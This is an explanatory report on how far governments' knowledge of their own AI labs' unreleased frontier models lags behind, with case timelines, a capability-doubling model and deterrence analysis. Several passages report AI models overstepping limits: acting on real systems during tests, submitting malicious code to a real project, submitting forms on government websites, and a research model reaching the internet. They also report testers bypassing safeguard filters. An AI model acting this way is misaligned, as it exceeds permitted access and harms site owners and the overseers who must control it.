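# What governments know about their own AI companies' unreleased models

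## What is an unreleased frontier model, and who can see it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, often called labs, build these models, and their employees use each one before any customer can. A model is unreleased until the lab offers it to the public, even if a few selected outsiders have access. Some models stay unreleased for weeks, some for months and some permanently.

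A government can learn about most of its country's industries from the products they sell, but AI products can give it outdated information because the country's best model may be unreleased. A president or prime minister relies on some estimate of what the country's own AI labs can do when warning a rival country, reassuring it, or judging how far behind it has fallen. The accuracy of that estimate depends first on who has seen the model and at what stage of its development.

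### One model from training run to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow because Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published unusually precise dates for it.

A frontier model begins with a training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Further training then turns it into an assistant. At this stage only the engineers running the job and the managers they report to can see the model, but they can already tell a good deal about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, records that early indications during training pointed to very strong general capabilities.

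During training, engineers save snapshots of the model and keep several variants. One is a "helpful-only" version, which researchers use to measure what the model can do without safeguards. Normally, only the lab's own researchers and testers handle these versions. So even inside the company, what "the model" can do depends on which version is tested and when.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab uses the model for its own work. Before this stage, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using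 the model under monitoring.

Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. The testers examined it for dangers such as cyberattack, manipulation and help with chemical or biological weapons.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic told the public about the model's abilities and announced that it would not make the model generally available. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave access to trusted partners, meaning organisations that a lab allows to use a model before a general release. These partners maintain important software and may use the model only for cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June the programme included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according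 to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. With access this wide, an engineer at a foreign company could have worked with the unreleased model daily while a senior official in Washington had only read about it.

Public release is the last stage, which a newer model reached instead of Mythos Preview. On 9 June Anthropic brought out one set of weights in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both described in its *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5, but filters screen for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplies it to Glasswing partners "in collaboration with the US government". A minister's adviser who bought access to Fable 5 and set it a hacking task would therefore be measuring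 something close to Opus 4.8, and could miss the newer model's strongest abilities even though it had been released.

Other labs follow much the same path. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also has a partner stage. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

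### Two definitions of internal deployment

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and an independent co-author. It defines the term as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and distinguishes internal deployment from development. A model counts as internally deployed if it is doing useful work for the company, but not if it is still under construction.

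The word "exclusively" stopped fitting Mythos Preview once Glasswing partners had access, even though Anthropic's own staff may have been using the model just as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining internal deployment by what a model is used for, not who can use it. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside a lab, meaning those that materially shape the lab's research, development or infrastructure. These include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining systems the lab depends on. A model on sale to the public still counts if the lab also uses it to build its next model.

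Under the first definition, a government would ask about models the public doesn't have, and under the second it would also ask what a lab is doing with models already released. The first question is more pressing for a leader whose picture of the home labs may be out of date, so this report uses "internal deployment" as Stix and colleagues do. The second question also matters where the speed of future progress is at issue.

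### Why a lab keeps a model inside

A company's strongest reason to keep a model to itself is probably the model's use in research. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do part of their work is worth a great deal to their employer. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, in which case the gains from using the model internally might far exceed the revenue from selling access. Nothing on that scale has happened, but Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic already put the average productivity gain among its staff from Mythos Preview at fourfold.

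A company can use a model early and also sell it, so this reason explains only the early use. The other motives have to explain why a lab would refuse to sell the model.

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking ability, and that its formal safety policy had not required the restriction. Wider access would depend on adequate safeguards. Axios reported that in one Anthropic test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

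Security is a related motive for withholding a model, though the case is less clear. Releasing a model allows distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and Fable 5 has filters meant to prevent this. But an unreleased model can still be stolen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that merely storing powerful weights creates a risk of theft for as long as the weights exist. METR conceded that hiding a model's existence or abilities offers some protection, since thieves have less idea what to look for. It still objected to labs developing models in secret, because the public cannot prepare for abilities it doesn't know about.

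Competition is another reason to keep a model internal. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach some very advanced system takes most of the market, a lab does best to keep both the model and news of it from its rivals. Their clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, which has named a safe superintelligence as its only product. They infer that every model it builds on the way will probably stay in-house. Outsiders can't easily tell this motive apart from safety. For example, Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with filters that block help with building frontier models, on the grounds that other developers might lack adequate safeguards, but the filters also hinder Anthropic's competitors.

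Cost is the least convincing of the usual explanations. A large model is expensive to run, and chips serving customers aren't available for research, but a lab can pass the expense on. eWeek reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic still put Fable 5 on general sale.

Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that a growing number of the most advanced systems would stay inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as they were in use. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners, but two months later it sold the public a filtered version of a stronger model.

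### Why internal use leaves so little trace

When a lab releases a model, people it does not control start producing information about it. Customers describe what went well or badly, academics run experiments, journalists report on it and competitors analyze it. A civil servant with no special access can read all of this within days. None of this happens when a model is used only internally. According to Kwon and Casper, information then leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. It may not even be clear when to start asking, because staff can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other tools without ever declaring a new version.

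An unreleased model can exist for months before the public learns of it. In 2023 a journalist reported an Anthropic employee as saying that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. Stix and colleagues cite the remark among the limited public evidence they found on the subject.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with two older industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. Even where the law now requires AI labs to report, a regulator has no comparable way to find out independently which internal models exist.

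Outsiders can see more of the labs' unreleased models than they used to. By 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, as Charnock and colleagues describe. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a lab with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. METR and Apollo Research were among the first four organisations. These are improvements, but each depends on an invitation from the lab, and the people invited do not work for a government.

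### What there is to know

Asking whether the government knows about a model combines questions that Kwon and Casper rightly distinguish: whether the model exists, what it can do, and what the lab is using it for.

That an unreleased model exists is the easiest fact to learn about it, since one sentence can convey it. In August 2026, OpenAI told the public, and therefore foreign governments, about an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

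Developers have to test a model to learn what it can do, and their conclusions can change quickly. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An official briefed in mid-August would have had a different understanding of the model from one briefed in September.

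How a lab uses a model is the hardest thing for an outsider to see, because examining the model doesn't show it. Two labs could have identical models, and one might use its copy to tidy up code while the other lets it design a successor with little supervision. To tell them apart, an outsider would need facts like those Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose, such as how long the model works without human steering and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Governments have good reason to care, because what a lab does with its models today affects how soon the next one arrives.

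### Who in government might know it

People in the same government can know very different amounts about an unreleased model. There may be a technical agency whose staff can run the model and score the results. The national security staff, who prepare decisions on defence and foreign policy, would see at most a summary of those results, alongside intelligence about other countries. The head of government may hear a few sentences. When Anthropic wrote that government organisations had tested Mythos Preview, it established that some technical staff knew a good deal about the model, but not whether any president or prime minister did. Loose claims about what "the government" knows often ignore this difference.

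Four public bodies recur in what follows:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for electronic intelligence. Under an executive order of June 2026 its director designates "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber capabilities.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced AI.
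- The European AI Office, within the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

CAISI and AISI are clearly technical agencies, with deep access in some cases. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both agencies non-public versions of the filters that guard their models, and that the government testers found ways to bypass the filters, which the companies then blocked. The NSA is harder to classify because it has the engineers to test a model but is also part of the national security side of government. The European AI Office answers to the Commission, so what it learns has to pass from an EU institution to a national government before it reaches the leader of any member state.

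Leaders use such knowledge, or do without it, when they send deterrent signals, give assurances and make threat assessments. A deterrent signal is a statement or act meant to persuade a rival that an attack or challenge would do it more harm than good, such as a warning that a cyberattack on the power grid will be answered in kind. An assurance is a promise that the rival will not be harmed if it holds back, or a denial that some feared capability exists. A threat assessment is an official judgement of what a rival can do and intends to do. Officials usually assess a rival by comparing it with their own side, so an estimate that a rival's AI is a year behind is also a claim about their own country's AI.

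## How far behind the labs has the government's picture been?

In the best-documented case, senior US officials heard about a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, within five weeks of its first use inside the lab. For most other models, the public record includes the announcement date, and sometimes the date training ended, but not when the lab first spoke to the government about the model. The available dates limit how long the delay could have been but don't show its actual length.

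### How officials learned about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. The first public sign that officials knew about it came 33 days later, on 29 March. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that day that Anthropic was "privately warning top government officials" that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic must have begun its warnings before Axios heard of them, so the real delay was shorter, perhaps by weeks.

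By the end of March, readers of the business press could know roughly what Anthropic was telling the administration in private. Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and Axios quoted the post in the same article.

Some companies were ahead of both. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said many of its partners had already been using it for several weeks. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, notes this and lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Engineers at some of these firms were probably working with the model by mid-March. Government organisations also tested it before the announcement, but the dates are unclear.

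An Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior officials across the government before "external release", according to The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). The phrase is ambiguous because partners had early access to the model. If it means before 7 April, the statement adds nothing to the Axios report. If it means before the first partners received the model, officials heard about it by about mid-March, some three weeks after internal use began.

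About a week before the Mythos announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the safety of their models, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later described a call in April, possibly the same one, in an article reposted as SarkariForms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vance, alarmed partly by an earlier White House briefing, warned the chief executives on that call that the new models could bring cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle.

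On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street executives to discuss the danger, The Hill reported. The Journal covered the episode again in September, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One senior official called the model's preview and staged rollout a "red flashing light". Officials then held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's summary of the Journal's reporting, *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026).

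People who had an accurate picture would not have reacted like this, but a delay of five weeks or less can't explain all of the surprise. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Hill that many in the administration were only now realising that AI had not reached the plateau that some officials had predicted the summer before. He added that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". An official who had believed in a plateau since the summer of 2025 was most of a year out of date by April, however promptly Anthropic called. Secrecy was not the cause, because several stronger models had gone on public sale in the meantime.

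Some of the later disagreements had causes other than ignorance. In May, White House adviser David Sacks persuaded President Trump to drop a planned executive order on government review of models, which angered Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They later pressed Trump to sign a weaker version, which became the June 2026 order. By then all of them knew about Mythos, but Sacks thought the threat was manageable if companies used the new tools to strengthen their own security.

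### How unevenly the news spread

Knowledge of the model spread slowly through the rest of the government. In mid-April the Treasury was still trying to get access, while JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were already testing the model on their own systems, according to the Miami Herald. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American banks and power plants against hackers, didn't have access on 21 April either, though some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

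Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in the middle of the month (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). A chief information officer who had no earlier source but the press received the official account 72 days after internal use began, more than twice the delay for the officials Anthropic warned in March.

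The president's own knowledge is harder to establish. Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House on 17 April. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been brushing off the question, and a president can know about a model without knowing about a meeting.

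Even officials who knew what the model could do did not fully know who was using it. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it learned around the start of June that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government when widening access, and that it had cut off the customer, a global telecoms company, without any threat from the administration. The two accounts conflict over how cooperative Anthropic was, but the administration clearly felt that it had found out late.

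### Other models and incidents

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, about seven months before the model's public release. Cecilia Kang and Adam Satariano reported in The New York Times in March 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had demonstrated the model to several members of Congress that January, about five months after training ended. The demonstration did not necessarily reach anyone who advised the president on security.

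A more recent case is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which it published on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The model behind the agents must have existed for at least that long before the announcement, and probably much longer, because OpenAI had to train it and get it working before running thousands of copies on one problem. If officials first heard of this ability from the news, they learned about it only after OpenAI had used it.

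The dates are equally incomplete for the incidents of summer and autumn 2026, in which models acted on real systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI's systems were involved in an incident affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Raw Story reported that the incident involved hundreds of coordinated agents and deepened concern in the White House. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July and 9 September, both from cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October and covered milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

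In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Because the test was the government's own, it did not depend on a lab to learn of the incident. The institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, the company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A leader might want to know about a pause like this at once, because it briefly changes how fast the country's best lab is progressing.

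The table compares these cases. "By" marks the latest possible date, and "not known" means the public record has no date.

| Model, and when it existed or was in use | Government told | Public told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: training finished August 2022 | January 2023 (members of Congress) | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI; Kang and Satariano |
| Claude Mythos Preview: internal use from 24 February 2026 | By 29 March 2026 | Leak by 29 March; announcement 7 April 2026 | Anthropic; Axios |
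| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model: in use at least 88 hours before 8 September 2026 | Not known | 8 September 2026 (the proof) | Live Science |
| Claude models in cybersecurity tests: before the disclosures | Not known | 30 July and 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test: July 2026 | Not known, but a government body ran the test | By October 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
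| Claude models acting on real websites: before 9 October 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI research model that reached the internet: by 20 September 2026 | Not known | By November 2026 | OpenAI |

### Why a missing date is weak evidence

A lab may have briefed officials even where the government column is blank. Classified briefings leave no public record, and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose unclassified ones. The Miami Herald noted that, in April, neither Anthropic nor the government would say which federal agencies, if any, had early access to Mythos.

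Two months later, it emerged that the NSA knew a great deal about Mythos. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him the model broke into almost all of the classified systems involved within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no agency has publicly confirmed this. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) reports that the Associated Press described the event as a testing exercise and said Anthropic had been working with the intelligence agencies. Without Warner's remark, outsiders might still think the NSA had only read about the model.

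Officials knew before the public in other cases too. OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing a cyber model with abilities similar to Mythos's, a spokeswoman told the Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*.

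These examples show that the government sometimes learns about a model before the public does, but not that early notice is normal. Most of the evidence comes from the labs, which have an interest in appearing cooperative. Anthropic made its statements about Mythos during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. The cases also involve models with obvious security dangers, where a lab wanted the government's help or feared its anger. A company would have much less reason to tell the White House about a model that was merely very good at research, although such a model might matter just as much to a leader judging how long the country's lead would last.

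### What the models already do inside the labs

How much it matters that governments learn about the labs' internal models late depends on how much those models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures, reporting how often the company's AI agents finished research work without help. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

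An official still relying on the March figure in October would have underestimated the agents' success rate by half. But that rate covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, so it will understate the agents' progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve.

Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. As Charnock and colleagues noted, staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. According to the company's risk update, Anthropic used the model heavily, including for coding and generating data. But Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model fell short of its threshold for automated AI research, which is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. It held that conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than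 AI doing the research.

Individuals can see a fourfold gain while the lab gains much less, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run the experiment. Anthropic's overall judgement stayed the same for its next generation of models. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the new model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It found that the model was speeding up internal research in line with existing trends, and outside testing by METR supported this.

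The labs sometimes publish evidence about models they have not named. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5 and includes notes on how it covers unreleased models. A careful reader in government could have guessed from this that another strong model existed, but would still have needed to ask Anthropic what it was.

### Turning months into capability

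A delay of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

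If a leader's picture is L months old, the labs' best models can therefore handle tasks longer than the leader believes by a factor of

2^(L/3.6).

The factor is 1.8 for a gap of three months, 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year. It is only 1.2 for the 33 days before the first report of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, and 1.6 for the chief information officers briefed in May. The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release would give a factor of almost four at today's pace, but AI was improving more slowly then.

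The doubling time is uncertain. METR measured a best time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and, by November 2026, up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. Taken at face value, those figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which would lower the factor for a one-year gap from 10 to about 7. The calculation also assumes that unreleased models improve at the same rate as public ones. If internal models speed up research inside the labs, their lead could grow for a time.

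A smooth curve also hides sudden jumps. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. An official whose information was a month old when Mythos appeared could have missed much more than a month of normal progress in exploiting flaws, but would have missed almost nothing in a quieter month.

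### The age of the picture

A leader rarely acts on the day that a lab files a report. The age of the picture is the time between a lab reaching a capability and the leader acting on information that predates it. It has three parts:

age = wait for the next report + processing + time since the briefing.

Suppose that labs report every three months, as California already requires for summaries of some internal risks. A new capability can appear at any point between two reports, so the average wait is half the interval, or 1.5 months. Suppose also that officials take a month to check the report and turn it into a briefing, and that the leader acts a month after hearing it. The leader's information is then 3.5 months old, and the labs' best models could handle tasks about twice as long as the leader thinks (2^(3.5/3.6) ≈ 2).

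Both of the one-month figures are assumptions, and the result depends on them heavily:

| Reporting arrangement | Age of the picture | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, a month for each later step | 3.5 months | 2.0 |
| The same, but the capability appears just after a report | 5 months | 2.6 |
| Monthly reports, a month for each later step | 2.5 months | 1.6 |
| Quarterly reports, a week for each later step | 2 months | 1.5 |
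| Reports every six months, a month for each later step | 5 months | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, more than half of the delay happens after a report reaches the government. Faster handling in Washington would shorten the delay slightly more than tripling the number of reports would, and it would put no extra work on the labs. Direct contact can be quicker than any of these schedules, as with Mythos, which top officials heard about within five weeks.

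The formula assumes that a lab reports a capability as soon as the next report is due, but the lab may first have to decide that the capability needs reporting, which adds a further delay. Under the safety policy that applied to Mythos, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that the 30 days began only when the company "determined" that the model posed such risks, and that the policy set no deadline for deciding this. The post expresses uncertainty about whether Anthropic broke the rule. A government rule with the same wording would set no limit on how out of date the government's information could be.

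### Why twice the task length isn't twice the power

The factor of two measures how much a leader underestimates AI at software work, not a country's military strength. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A commander planning to disable an enemy's air defences usually gets one attempt, against people trying to stop it, and would want much better odds. The attack would also need a way into the network, up-to-date intelligence about the target and enough chips to run the model, and a longer time horizon doesn't improve any of these.

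Progress on one kind of task is also a poor guide to progress on another. OpenAI's agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that serves models, even though both are technical jobs in the same company. Success rates probably differ even more between less similar tasks, such as writing software and tracking submarines.

In some cases, though, a doubling could matter more than it sounds. If a cyberattack takes a skilled team 40 hours, a model that manages 20-hour tasks may fail at it almost every time, while a successor that manages 40-hour tasks would succeed about half the time. A leader whose information was 3.5 months old would then believe that the country lacked an ability it already had. For many other military tasks the same delay would make no difference, and only people who know both the model and the weapon could tell which case applied.

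## How does a leader's ignorance distort deterrence and threat assessment?

A leader's outdated picture of their country's AI labs does damage abroad only once the leader says or decides something because of it. The effect then depends on how a rival interprets the leader's words. Political scientists developed most of the theory of such interpretation long before AI companies existed.

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, some settlement should nearly always exist that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is a commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain later. The other is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Because a weak government will also claim to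 be strong, rivals doubt the claims of a strong one.

In Fearon's account, the government holds the private information, but with an unreleased model a company holds it, so a leader can't reveal or conceal what the company hasn't told the government.

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only alongside an assurance, because the rival has to believe that holding back will spare it the punishment. Robert Jervis observed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see one another as more centralised and coordinated than they are, and so mistake muddle for planning. A government that makes this mistake will assume that an American president knows what OpenAI is running in its data centres, and will interpret the president's threats and assurances as if they were based on that knowledge.

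These ideas suggest four ways a leader's ignorance could cause trouble. All four are theoretical when applied to unreleased AI models. There is no well-documented case yet of any of them changing what a country did, although earlier crises offer partial parallels.

### An honest denial that looks like a lie

Suppose a lab has built a model that can break into most military networks, and its staff have been using it for two months. The president hasn't heard about it, but a rival country's spies have. When the rival's leader raises the matter at a summit, the president sincerely replies that no such model exists. The rival's leader knows this is false, concludes that the president is lying, and gives less weight to the president's next promise, even if it is sincere.

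This requires a foreign government to know more about a lab than the lab's own government does, which is more plausible than it sounds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold called security "shockingly lax" even at the biggest Western labs and said that China had benefited.

A short calculation shows how much a denial is worth. Suppose the rival starts by giving a 30% chance that a secret model exists. A leader without such a model always denies having one. An informed leader who does have one denies it only 20% of the time, and otherwise admits it or refuses to answer. A leader who has one without knowing it denies it every time. Let q be the chance, in the rival's view, that the leader would not know. If the model exists, the rival hears a denial with probability 0.2 + 0.8q. If it doesn't exist, the rival is certain to hear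 one. By Bayes' rule, the rival's estimate after the denial is

0.3(0.2 + 0.8q) / [0.3(0.2 + 0.8q) + 0.7].

When the rival is sure that the leader is informed, q is 0 and the formula gives 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival should think it is, if it later learns that the model did exist, that the leader lied.

| Chance the leader wouldn't know (q) | Rival's estimate after a denial | Chance the denial was a lie, if the model turns out to exist |
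|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 64% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

A president's denial does little to calm a crisis if rivals believe that the White House is poorly informed about the labs. If they believe it is well informed, the denial works at first, but looks like deliberate deception if it turns out to be false. Even a rival that allows a 10% chance that the president didn't know should conclude that the president probably lied. If Jervis was right about how governments see each other, many rivals will put that chance below 10%.

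The result depends on the invented figure of 20%. If rivals expect every informed leader with a secret model to deny it, a denial leaves their estimate at 30% whether or not the leader is informed, so ignorance does no harm. Denials are useful only between governments that expect some honesty from each other.

The Cuban missile crisis produced something close to an honest but false denial. According to *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, visited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 23 October 1962 and complained of Russian "duplicity", because Dobrynin had told him about six weeks earlier that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba. Years later, in *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin*, Dobrynin said "we were not told" about missiles that could reach half of the United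 States.

If Dobrynin's account is true, Kennedy was wrong to think the ambassador was lying but right to think the Soviet government was, since it knew about the missiles and had not told him. With an unreleased model, a government might deny a capability that exists without anyone in it lying. The president would struggle to prove this to a rival, who would find it hard to believe.

A leader's ignorance weakens promises about the future less than it weakens denials. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A president can promise this without knowing what each lab has built, but the promise will reassure a rival only if the rival also believes that the government controls the labs. Sarah Kreps warns in *The Artificial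 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that signalling could weaken because commercial developers lead the field and follow their own timetables. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control very advanced AI built by a private lab.

### Threats that claim too much or too little

A leader who misjudges the home labs can get the size of a threat wrong in either direction.

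Suppose a president has heard that a new model can shut down any power grid, and threatens to use it against a rival, but the model works on test systems and fails against most real ones. If the rival knows this, perhaps because its own engineers have similar models, it will ignore the threat and may discount other threats that are real. If the rival doesn't know, the threat could work for a time.

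A leader's ignorance can also make threats too weak. A US president may threaten only sanctions and conventional cyberattacks, unaware that a lab has a far stronger hacking model. The rival decides it can withstand that response and attacks. If the president had known about the model, a stronger threat might have prevented the attack, since the United States could have retaliated more severely than the rival was willing to accept.

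Nikita Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages" while privately worrying about how far behind it was, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. Because he knew the truth, he could limit the danger to his own side by avoiding confrontations that would have required the missing missiles. A leader who believes an inflated account of what an AI model can do lacks that reason for caution.

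Official language can also confuse the message. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts the president's use of the term with its usual meaning in AI research, a system far better than humans at nearly every mental task. When an American official now says that the country has super intelligence, a foreign analyst can't tell from the words whether a lab has made a breakthrough or the official is following the order.

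### Red lines the home labs have already crossed

A red line is a threshold that one state warns another not to cross. A leader can't choose one sensibly without knowing how advanced the country's own AI labs are.

The success rate of OpenAI's research agents doubled to 46% between March and October 2026. Nobody has proposed a red line based on this figure, but suppose that in October a president still relying on the March number had warned that any country whose AI passed 40% would face retaliation. An American company would already have passed that threshold. A rival that knew this might conclude that the president wanted a monopoly. It might also adopt the same rule and treat the American lab as a legitimate target.

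The abilities that matter are hard to measure and keep changing, so a better number wouldn't solve the problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, listed three requirements for a red line in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and the state drawing it must be able to communicate it clearly. AI makes all three difficult. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and later training or better tools can raise a finished model's abilities in ways they didn't foresee. A lab could therefore cross a line before its own staff noticed, and the leader would find out even later.

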